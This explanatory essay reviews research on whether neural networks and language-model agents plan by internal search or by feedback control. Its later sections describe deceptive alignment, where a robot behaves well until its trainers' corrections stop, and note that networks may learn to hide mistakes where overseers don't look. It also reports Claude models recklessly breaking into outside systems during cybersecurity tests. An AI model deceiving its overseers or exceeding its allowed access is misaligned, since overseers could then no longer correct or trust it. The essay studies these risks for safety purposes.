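*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why it matters to test whether a model uses information, as well as whether the information is present. Ma and Rui trained probes on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In larger models, the probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break between the two lines of a couplet. But when Ma and Rui patched the line break with activations from a couplet with another rhyme, only one of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, changed its rhyme substantially. It switched in up to 63% of cases,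 though this figure is rough because they used only five pairs of prompts. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy the rhyme to the line break. The other models seem to look back at the last word of the first line whenever they need the rhyme.

A model might also keep track of options that it doesn't use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looked for these by compressing a model's activations into a small set of codes and measuring the mutual information between them. In tasks with several correct answers, such as finding a path, the activations kept information about correct continuations that the model didn't write. This is evidence that models represent several options, but not that they evaluate them. The method also measures averages without changing anything in the model, so it can't show that the unused continuations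 affect the choice.

### Gradient descent in the activations

A different claim is that transformers optimize internally by running gradient descent in their activations, while their weights stay fixed. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made this argument in 2023 for models that learn from examples in their input. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new number $x$, and the model has to predict the matching $y$ using a rule of the form $y = wx$. If we start at $w=0$ and take one gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ on half the sum of squared errors, the prediction is

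$$\hat{y}=\alpha\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and $\alpha=0.2$, the step gives $w=2$, so the prediction for $x=3$ is 6. A simplified attention head can compute the same prediction by multiplying the new $x$ by each earlier $x_i$ and using the results to weight the $y_i$ in a sum. Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on such problems behaved much like gradient descent, and described this as mesa-optimization.

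Lingfeng Shen and colleagues replied the same year that these results came from simplified networks trained specifically on regression problems. In LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, they found that putting examples in the prompt changed the model's answers differently from training it on the same examples by gradient descent. The order of the examples also affected the two methods differently. The equation shows what attention can compute, which may differ from what a language model does with ordinary text.

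Taufeeque and colleagues add that fitting a regression line isn't the behaviour of an agent. Even if large language models did run gradient descent internally, that wouldn't make them searchers, because they would be adjusting a single estimate.

### How the networks compare

| System | Represents several options? | Evaluates each one? | Does the evaluation cause the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | yes | yes, but crudely | yes |
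| Leela's chess network | probably | not shown directly | future moves affect the choice, but later layers can override them |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a couplet | yes, two rhymes | not shown | not shown |
| Gemma-2-2B writing the same couplet | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence |
| Qwen-3 choosing "a" or "an" | one planned word | not shown | the planned word affects the choice |
| Small transformers fitting a line | no | no | does not apply |

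Only the Sokoban network meets all three conditions, and its evaluation is crude. Leela's network comes close. The language models look ahead, but there is little evidence that they compare options, partly because researchers have mostly looked for the word a model is going to write rather than for scores attached to words it rejects. A direct test would be to find two options in the activations, change how good one appears without removing it, and check whether the model switches to the other. The open models in these studies are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so its rarity in models with 14 billion parameters is weak evidence about what the largest models do.

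## Language-model agents: acting step by step or searching over attempts

Studies of trained networks have found little evidence that language models compare options while they produce a word. But the software around a model can add control, by having the model work through a task step by step and correct its course, or selection, by drawing many attempts from the model and keeping the best.

### The agent loop

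A language-model agent is a model connected to tools, such as a file editor or a shell, which runs typed commands on a computer. It works in a loop:

1. The model reads the text so far, which contains its instructions, its earlier actions and their results.
2. It writes some reasoning about what to do next.
3. It calls a tool.
4. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the loop starts again.

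Suppose we ask an agent to repair a function that counts the days between two dates. A test fails because the function finds one day between 28 February and 1 March 2028, when there are two. The agent opens the file, sees that the code gives February 28 days every year, and makes every fourth year a leap year. It runs the tests again. The first one now passes, but another fails, because 1900 wasn't a leap year. The agent excludes century years, which breaks a test for the year 2000. It makes an exception for years divisible by 400, and all the tests pass.

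This is feedback control of a single trajectory. The test results are measurements, the edits are corrections, and the model is the policy, since it maps everything observed so far to the next action. Each edit changes the file that the next edit starts from, and the agent does not compare alternative repairs. If the agent had written the function and stopped without running tests, its control would have been open loop.

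### Searching over attempts

With best-of-n, the software could instead make eight copies of the folder, ask the model for one repair in each, and run the tests on all of them. Perhaps five repairs only add a leap year every fourth year, two also exclude century years, and one gets everything right. The software keeps that one and deletes the other seven. The tests serve as a verifier, which scores the attempts.

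A majority vote needs no checker. The software draws several answers and returns the most common one, which suits mathematics problems with numerical answers. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that voting suits programs less well, because code is hard to sort into matching answers. A vote also fails when most attempts make the same mistake, as five of the eight repairs do here.

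Tree search compares partial solutions. The model writes several possible first steps, a scorer estimates how promising each one is, and the search extends the best. This avoids finishing solutions that began badly, but scoring unfinished work is often harder than testing a complete program.

Evolutionary program search keeps a population of programs. A model proposes changes to some of the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the high scorers become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, class it as a hybrid because it draws many programs at once and also builds on earlier ones. This kind of search is cumulative selection, but the variation isn't blind in Campbell's sense, since the model reads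 a program before changing it.

Zhang and colleagues' own system puts the agent's corrections inside a best-of-n search. For each competitive programming problem, it starts 16 independent threads. In each thread, a model writes a program, then judges it several times. If every verdict is favourable, the thread stops. Otherwise, the model reads one of the unfavourable verdicts and revises the program, for up to 16 rounds. The system returns the program with the most favourable verdicts from any thread or round. It breaks ties in favour of earlier rounds, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to spoil a correct program.

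Each thread steers one program, and the last step selects among all the programs. On 456 hard problems, the system's single final answer was right as often as a perfect judge's pick from 16 of the underlying model's programs would be. The system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

### Reasoning within one text

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. For the date function, a model might write down three leap-year rules, check each against 1900 and 2000, and keep the one that passes. This counts as selection because the model compares candidates, and it never writes the rejected rules to the file.

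The passage is also a single trajectory. The model can abandon an option but can't delete it, and everything it writes afterwards depends partly on the earlier text. In a 2025 paper cited by Gu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues used the term "tunnel vision" for one result, in which a model's first imperfect steps commit it to a poor line of reasoning. Written reasoning therefore lies between the two designs. It can contain a search, but unlike in best-of-n, the candidates aren't independent.

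Longer reasoning often gives better answers. As Zhang and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of its average reasoning length. But with standard attention, the computation grows with the square of the length. At around 100,000 tokens per answer, one training step took about four hours on 256 processors. Beyond some length, it makes sense to spend additional computation on several shorter pieces of reasoning.

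### Revising an answer or starting again

Those texts can be independent attempts, which researchers call parallel sampling, or each can revise the one before, which they call sequential sampling. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time. Eight independent attempts include a correct one 83% of the time. If error messages raise the chance of success to 35% for each revision, a chain of one fresh attempt and seven revisions includes a correct one 96% of the time. But if the model mostly repeats itself and each revision succeeds only 5% of the time, the chain includes a correct one 44% of the time.

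Gu and colleagues' study, published in April 2026, compared parallel and sequential sampling on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For parallel sampling, they drew 64 answers to each problem and took majority votes within smaller random groups of those answers. For sequential sampling, they ran chains of eight answers and repeated each chain eight times. Between answers, they either told the model "Please re-answer" or asked it to find problems in its previous response and improve it. The model saw its earlier answers but not the full reasoning behind them.

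Parallel sampling did better with all three models in the main comparison: Qwen3-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Asking the models to find their mistakes worked less well than asking again, and sometimes lowered Qwen3's accuracy.

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for parallel sampling's advantage. One was voting, but the gap remained when they applied the same vote to the chains, and even when a perfect judge picked the best answer from each method. Another was that the models handled longer inputs poorly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming questions was about 63% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code placed before the question and 62% without it.

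The third explanation, that the chains explore too little, fitted best. On programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had an average similarity of 0.96 within a chain and 0.88 across independent attempts, on a measure that scores identical answers as 1. In one chain, Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row with nearly the same argument, when the correct answer was 735. Some attention heads also copied patterns from earlier answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

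The study matched the number of answers rather than the amount of computation. The models reasoned much more briefly when they could see an earlier answer, so the chains used less computation on each attempt. Part of the gap may therefore come from shorter reasoning, although the researchers treat this brevity as a symptom of the same failure to explore.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found the opposite when sequential and parallel sampling had the same token limits. Sharma and Chopra tested five open models on two years of AIME problems and a set of graduate-level science questions, with three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. Sequential sampling won 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. The largest difference was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B with six attempts solved 76.7% of the problems sequentially and 30.0% in parallel.

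The token limit may explain much of this result. A hard AIME problem can take far more than 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so many independent attempts may have hit the limit before finishing. In Sharma and Chopra's sequential method, each new attempt could continue the earlier reasoning, so the chain was in effect one long piece of reasoning with pauses. Gu and colleagues' models, by contrast, had room to finish each attempt and then had to reconsider a complete answer. According to *MarkovScale* (2026), sequential sampling often gains less than independent sampling but uses tokens more efficiently.

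The feedback a model gets between attempts also matters. A model that is only asked to answer again gets no new measurement, so it can react only to its own earlier text. In their programming experiments, Gu and colleagues at first gave the chains errors from only a few public tests, and parallel sampling stayed ahead. When they also supplied errors from the hidden tests that decide whether a program is correct, the chains caught up for two of three models. We would expect this of a controller whose sensor has improved. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that such complete feedback usually isn't available in practice.

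### Hard problems and repeated answers

Parallel sampling requires a very large number of attempts on problems that a model rarely solves. To have a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, we need about 22 attempts if each succeeds one time in ten, 230 if one in a hundred does, and 2,300 if one in a thousand does. If a set of problems is spread evenly over these levels of difficulty, each harder group requires about ten times as many attempts as the last. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that, once the easy problems are solved, each new one often requires exponentially more computation. This growth depends on how difficulty is distributed, but it reflects the main weakness of independent attempts, which is that the model makes each one without using information from the others.

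Revision could avoid this by building on partial progress, but Rance and colleagues found that it usually stops too soon. They tested three ways of revising answers with three models and three sets of mathematics problems and games. By the fourth step, an average of 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor, a set of answers that the process rarely leaves. A thermostat's target temperature is also an attractor, and a useful one, because the thermostat measures the room's temperature. The revision methods received no outside information about whether an answer was right, so they could settle on a wrong answer as firmly as on a right one.

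Switching models helped, because one model may move on from an answer that another is stuck on. For each call, Rance and colleagues picked at random from three models, two of them much weaker than the third. The share of runs stuck by the fourth step was about 21 percentage points lower than with the strongest model alone. The mixed runs also found correct answers to a larger share of problems, by 3.3 percentage points, than the same number of independent attempts by the same mixture.

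The mixture was also more likely to abandon correct answers after finding them, and in its simple form it didn't improve the final result. A schedule that moved from the mixture to the strongest model raised final accuracy on one set of olympiad problems by 2.2 points. An outside checker would have made the schedule unnecessary, since the software could have stopped as soon as a correct answer appeared.

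Independent attempts might also share what they find before they finish. If one attempt at a proof produces a useful lemma, the others normally can't use it. *BatchParScale* (Raaschou-Jensen, Kaya and Elliott, 2026) describes a network that lets parallel streams read selected parts of one another's activations. This design improved general language prediction, but specific facts didn't pass reliably between streams.

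### Checkers and actions that can't be undone

Selecting among completed attempts requires a way to check them and a way to keep failed ones from doing lasting harm. The date function meets both conditions because its tests run in seconds and the software can delete a bad copy.

The checker has to be more accurate on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose it accepts 96% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If half the candidates are correct, about 91% of the programs it accepts are right. If only one candidate in a hundred is correct, about 9% are right, because the wrong programs it accepts far outnumber the correct ones. Drawing more candidates doesn't change this percentage. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to judge programs before training it to write them, which raised the share of accepted programs that were right from about 78% to 89% on their training mixture. That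 share would be lower on problems the model seldom solves.

The second condition rules out many ordinary actions. An agent can't send a customer ten different emails and keep the one with the best reply. It can draft ten and send one, but then the checker must predict the customer's reaction. This is planning in a model, as with the robots that push blocks, and it inherits the model's errors. After sending the email, the agent can send a correction or an apology. Both are control, because they start from a situation where the customer has read the first message.

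Some actions are only partly reversible. An agent that books a flight for the wrong day can cancel and rebook if the ticket is refundable, though perhaps at a higher price. If the ticket is non-refundable, the mistake costs the fare. A test copy can also differ from the original. A change to a database might work on a copy with a hundred rows but crash the real one, which has a hundred million.

An agent can therefore use selection in one part of a task and have to rely on control in the next. It might test eight repairs to a website on separate copies and keep the best. After installing that repair on the live site, it can watch the error rate and restore the old version if something goes wrong, but it can't recover any orders lost in the meantime.

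### A model's ceiling and its floor

Selection depends on the best a model can do in several attempts, while a single course of action depends on how often the model fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured both with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions.

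The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strictest measure, a model passed a family of four question versions only if it answered every version correctly four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. All five solved every family at least once in 16 tries.

The table shows how repetition affects results for four of the models. The first three numeric columns cover a single question, and the last covers a family of questions.

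| Model | One try | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right | All 16 tries right across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

With four tries at the same question, a perfect checker would raise the score of GPT-6 Luna, a small model, by more than ten points. It would barely help GPT-6.2 Astra, which tends to get a question right every time or wrong every time. Errors cluster in the other strong models too. If each try failed independently 3% of the time, a model would get all 16 tries right in only 61% of families, but the top five did so in 86%. Solving a family at least once doesn't help someone who needs the answer to one particular version.

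The scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They also gave the models no tools, so the test leaves out an agent's main advantage, its ability to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 3% of its steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It then completes a 100-step task about 5% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds 74% of the time. Catching a mistake doesn't help if the agent can't repair it, as with a payment to the wrong account.

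Correction also requires accurate perception. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in reading images, where additional reasoning helped least. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. If an agent operating a computer misreads the screen, it can keep correcting toward the wrong state, like a thermostat with a faulty thermometer, and thinking for longer won't fix the misreading.

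### Teams of agents

Mathematical proof suits both designs unusually well. A computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean, and a failed proof does no harm. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's model, Claude, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days.

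Dozens of agents worked in parallel. Anthropic explains that they decided what to prove next using a shared graph, which linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Splitting the theorem turned one enormous search into thousands of smaller ones. Once Lean accepted an intermediate theorem, the team could keep it whatever happened elsewhere, so partial successes added up, as they do in cumulative selection.

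Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement was the right one to prove. According to Anthropic's technical report, the agents therefore also checked one another's statements. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

A second experiment repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and simpler tools. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that it took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first, and produced a proof a seventh as long. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the first team, because the second used a newer model and began with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier work and a list of 60 statements to prove.

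One agent led the team and 999 helped. Each worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no internet access, where it could write part of a proof, run Lean, read the errors and revise. This is the same feedback loop as in the date example, with Lean in place of the tests. Each agent also had its own branch, a separate copy of the project's files, so its failed attempts didn't affect the other agents' work. When an agent submitted work to the shared copy, a grader checked it. The grader selects in the same crude way as Ashby's homeostat, since it keeps any candidate that passes and doesn't look for the best one.

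The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and record notes and finished work, which helped them avoid attempting the same thing. The experiment therefore wasn't a best-of-1,000. Such a team probably benefits mostly from dividing the work, with selection used to choose which pieces to keep. The database also lets agents adjust to what the others have done, so the team steers one project. Claude's early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, a failure of control that more agents wouldn't have fixed.

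A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, whereas the grader checked proofs after agents had written them. Checking afterwards is enough when the team can discard a bad result. An action that might do lasting damage has to be checked beforehand, based on a prediction of what it will do.

Coordination is harder when no one divides the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. An agent that calls another as a tool gets back a result it can check and reject. A peer keeps acting between messages, so each agent has to keep adjusting its actions to the changes others make.

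## Whether dangerous goal pursuit requires internal search

An agent can correct its work for days by reading error messages, without ever comparing two plans. Whether such an agent could be as dangerous as one that searches internally depends on whether a 2019 argument was right to attribute the danger to search.

### The argument for worrying about search

Under the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that internally searches for options that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues used "search" loosely enough to include gradient descent. The base objective is the standard training uses to judge the model, and the mesa-objective is the standard the model uses in its own search. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happens to produce.

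The argument that such models are dangerous has three premises:

1. A model that searches can find ways of reaching its objective that training never taught it.
2. The objective represented inside the model can differ from the one it was trained on.
3. A model that searches can plan around the people who oversee it.

A small calculation in the paper supports the first premise. Suppose a task comes in $N$ varieties, each requiring a different policy, and training can supply $P$ bits of optimization. Training spends $f(x)$ bits on enabling the network to do $x$ bits of optimization itself whenever it meets one of the varieties. It divides the rest among the varieties, so each one gets a total of

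$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

The paper leaves $f$ open. If we choose $f(x)=x^2$ and $P=10{,}000$, the total is highest at $x=N/2$. With $N=10$ varieties, the network does 5 of about 1,000 bits itself. With $N=100$, it does 50 of 125. More varied tasks therefore favour networks that work out what to do on the spot. But the formula doesn't require a network to do this by search. A cruise control, for example, adapts to new hills by feedback.

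For the second premise, Hubinger and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot whose objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well in training, but later it might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. Training may even favour such proxies because they save computation. For example, it is much simpler for a child to dislike pain than to care only about spreading its genes and have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

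The paper's example for the third premise is a robot on a small grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot runs five times, and the trainers can correct it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective, and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. A robot that knows all this and compares the two plans will behave well until training ends. The paper calls this deceptive alignment, which requires an objective that extends beyond the next correction, some model of the standard that training applies, and an expectation that the corrections will stop.

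The argument also relies on the paper's assumption that search makes a system's objective coherent. Mikulik's guess about unfamiliar situations would support this assumption but doesn't establish it.

### Learning after training has stopped

In 2020 Demski asked whether a network could be worrying without search. He distinguished mesa-searchers, which search internally, from mesa-controllers, which steer by learned feedback. Mesa-controllers sound safer if they are like thermostats, which don't plan using a model of the world. But researchers had trained networks by reinforcement learning on many short bandit problems and then frozen the weights. On new slot machines, these networks still improved during each episode by trying the arms and then staying with the best one. This learning took place in the activations instead of the weights. Demski found this more concerning than a "thermostat-like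 bag of heuristics", because a system that has learned how to learn can adapt to new situations and behave in new ways.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was unsurprising, because any good policy for an unknown slot machine has to use what it has already observed, just as a network that plays Pong has to use the ball's position. He thought the experiment provided almost no evidence of internal search, and he couldn't imagine an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning that didn't adapt in this way.

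Demski largely agreed, and had made a similar point about weather. If rain comes in streaks, a network trained on weather data will predict more rain after a rainy day. If the data contain many different patterns, the network has to infer from recent days which one holds. This begins to look like learning, though there is no sharp boundary. Demski expected larger networks to go further toward learning. He therefore came to think that learned goals would probably differ from intended ones, a possibility he had previously regarded as a "black swan event".

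Shah's reply is right about the experiment, since every closed-loop controller conditions its actions on what it observes. This explains why adaptation is normal, but not why it would be harmless. One commenter pointed to a network that learned to control many different robot hands and could adjust to an unfamiliar one far faster than it could have through further training. Another told Demski, "you're underestimating deep thermostats." A network that adapts this quickly could also adapt in pursuit of a wrong goal, but the bandit experiment doesn't show that it would have one.

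### A lander that looks for red ground

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI safety, described a system with a wrong goal and no search. Trainers reward a lunar lander for touching down on a landing pad, which always lies between two flags. In training the pad is also always red. The lander might then learn these rules:

- If there is red ground to the left, fire the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
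- If there is red ground to the right, do the reverse.
- If there is red ground directly below, fire both at 35%.

If someone later paints the pad blue and there is a red crater nearby, the lander will steer competently into the crater. Better information wouldn't help, because the lander already locates the red ground correctly.

Hubinger answered that this is still optimization, with an objective that depends on the situation. Barnett thought this used the word too broadly. Suppose we tell someone to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent an objective that this person maximizes, but it would only restate the instructions. Similarly, in the hot tub example, even a controller wired backwards optimized some objective once we allowed any objective at all.

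Hubinger's better objection was that he doubted a system could become capable enough to pose a serious risk without optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain". Barnett had imagined a larger system of the same kind, whose rules call on routines for proving theorems or finding the fastest way to Paris. A commenter pointed out that finding the fastest route involves search. Barnett replied that the outer rules are misdirected, not the search inside a routine. He may be right, but his most capable example still uses search. The lander therefore shows that a system without search can pursue a wrong goal, but not that it can become very powerful.

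### Whether people meet the definition

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett argued that the 2019 paper's definition of mesa-optimizers excludes humans, the paper's main example. He thought people usually rely mostly on intuition, then consider at most three or four alternatives before acting. He also doubted that the brain contains an explicit objective for comparing them. Since people can still be dangerous, he concluded that a system can be dangerous without meeting the definition.

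Barnett's estimate partly undermines his argument, because comparing three or four alternatives is selection. People may not, however, meet the definition's requirement of an explicit objective. One commenter objected that the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans, and asked for examples of people who were highly dangerous without doing so. Barnett accepted that some people deliberate like this, but said he meant ordinary actions such as walking around, finding food and talking to others.

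Another commenter used a prison to show why occasional search may be enough for dangerous goal pursuit. Alice thinks about escape all day. Bob mostly reads and socialises, but he works on escaping for an hour a day. Carol doesn't plan at all, but she would walk through an open door. The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, Carol's chance of finding all five open is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't apply to Bob, because he can look for a way to make all the layers fail at once. The guards should therefore treat him more like Alice, even though he is psychologically more like Carol.

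This is the best reason to care about search in particular, because safeguards that work well against accidents can fail against a planner. It also greatly weakens Barnett's point about people, since a system still searches even if it does so for only an hour a day.

Shah distinguished three levels of worry: a model might generalise badly in some arbitrary way, competently pursue a wrong goal, or contain an explicit search, world model and objective. He thought most readers of the 2019 paper worried about explicit search, and he wanted them to worry about wrong goals in general. One of the paper's authors basically agreed and was happy to drop the claim that dangerous agents are optimizers, but not the claim that a system's goals can differ from the standard used to train it.

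### Experiments with wrong goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that play simple video games. Each agent was a feedforward network that took in the screen image and chose an action.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin always at the right-hand end | coin in a random place | usually ran past the coin to the end |
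| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with shapes | reward for reaching a yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The agents kept their skills. In CoinRun, for example, they still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles on the way to the wrong place. Barnett proposed the game with keys and chests. Keys gave no reward by themselves, but they were scarce in training, so going to the nearest one was a good rule. Barnett had predicted that a simple network could learn this rule without searching.

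Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. The agent must earn little reward in the test, and its trajectories $\tau$ must on average satisfy

$$\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\;>\;\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left side is the probability of the trajectory if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. The right side is its probability if it came from a "device", a policy $d$ that wasn't optimised for anything. Somebody has to choose the weights $\eta$, which represent how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. Like other behavioural tests, this one can't show whether an agent searches.

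These experiments strongly support the second premise of the 2019 argument. They also suggest that the premise doesn't depend on search, since a network could easily follow "move right" or "go to the nearest key" as a fixed rule. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody checked whether these networks compared options, and Leela's chess network shows that a feedforward network can look ahead.

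More varied training helped. Agents went for the coin much more often when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), some agents that failed at the intended goal were still good at the proxy, which confirms that they hadn't simply lost their skills. The remedy is easiest to apply when developers know which coincidence to remove from the training data. That is obvious in a game with one coin, but may not be for a system trained on most of the internet.

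The games hardly test the first premise, because the agents used familiar skills to reach the wrong place and didn't have to invent anything. They don't test the third at all, because the agents had no overseers to plan around. Simple rules can produce some concealment. If trainers punish only the mistakes they notice, a network may learn to make mistakes where they don't look. But to invent a form of concealment that training never rewarded, a system would have to work out what its overseers will do. Comparing plans is the obvious way to do this, but a system might also reason backward from its goal along a single line, much as the General Problem Solver did.

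### How language models keep to a goal

The evidence that trained networks plan internally is strongest for Sokoban and chess. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) shows in some detail how a language model can keep to a goal with no demonstrated search. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They supplied the code for the earlier subtasks and looked for signs of the next one in the model's activations. They found a small set of attention heads whose output they could translate into a plain description of the next subtask. Three tokens before the model began writing a subtask's code, the description was right at least 90% of the time.

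A transformer has no running memory apart from its text, and it uses up a layer each time it passes a result from one token to the next. In this model, the goal became readable so late in the layers that it could have survived for only about 24 tokens, but it lasted well beyond 30. In a 2020 discussion of adaptation, one of Demski's readers had suggested that a transformer could rebuild what it needed from the text at every step. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that the model does this with goals. It keeps rereading the task, compares it with the code written so far, and does what remains.

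They tested the proposal by changing what the heads read. When they replaced the heads' task information with that from another prompt, the model wrote the other prompt's next subtask about 94% of the time, even in a different programming language. When they changed only the heads' record of progress, the model skipped a subtask it hadn't done about 57% of the time, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

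This is very close to feedback control, since the gap between the task and the work so far determines the next action. The experiments don't rule out that the attention heads also compare several unfinished subtasks with one another, which would be a shallow form of selection. The goals came from the prompt, whereas the 2019 argument concerns goals that training leaves in the network. The models also didn't reliably overcome unexpected obstacles over short stretches of text, so they lacked the persistence that would make a wrong goal dangerous.

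*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a goal that may have come from training. Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk through a grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

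They also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. So a model that is pursuing the goal can still fail because its map is poor. But when the researchers altered activations in single layers, the model's actions didn't change, so they couldn't show that this map guides its actions.

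*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses only behaviour to separate a model's ability to achieve a goal from its pursuit of that goal. It measures the model's skills on subtasks, then checks whether the model uses them fully in a larger task that needs them all. Most of the models it tested, which are now well out of date, did not use them fully. A low score could be reassuring, or it could just mean that the model is unreliable. No score, low or high, would show whether the model searches internally.

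*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that no such measurement is objective. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that doesn't. Even if there is cheese, we may not be able to tell whether the mouse wants that piece or any piece. Classifiers that read activations have the same problem, because someone has to choose the examples of goal-directed systems they learn from. The objection is convincing when the question is exactly what a system's goal is. But overseers can often ask a coarser question, such as how often a system gets past a barrier that should stop it, and answer it by counting.

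### What causes harm

A system causes harm by what it does, which depends on its goal, its abilities and what it can reach. Search matters here only as one source of ability. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas one that loses its abilities can cause only accidents. This is true whether the abilities come from search or from learned rules. Demski likewise described a compact network that doesn't search but acts exactly like an agent that does, and called it "exactly as concerning".

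In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. The break-ins were harmful whether the models compared several attacks internally, listed options in their written reasoning, or tried one command after another and reacted to the errors. Their outward behaviour doesn't show which of these they did.

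### What makes harm hard to predict

Two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an AI trained on labels that are always correct might learn to give either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The difference appears only when the AI labels code that deceives the engineer. This ambiguity affects every learned system, whether or not it searches.

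Search makes a system's methods harder to predict. Once we know the lander's three rules, we know everything it can do, including at the red crater. A lander that searched for a way to reach red ground might use a manoeuvre that nobody had considered. Knowing its objective would help us predict where it ended up but not how it got there, just as we can expect a strong chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. Safeguards usually block particular methods, so this unpredictability is the most important effect of internal search. The difference between following rules and searching is smaller for large networks, which may have learned far too many rules for anyone to list, and for systems that adapt during a task.

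### What an inspection could find

If a model searches, an inspector might find its options, their scores and the objective behind them. Hubinger hoped this structure would make such models easier to analyze and align. Barnett was concerned that a method for extracting an objective would fail on a system that has no such objective, even if it competently pursues something. Results from the coding model suggest that inspectors can find goals without first finding a search, though only goals written in the prompt and only in models whose activations they can read.

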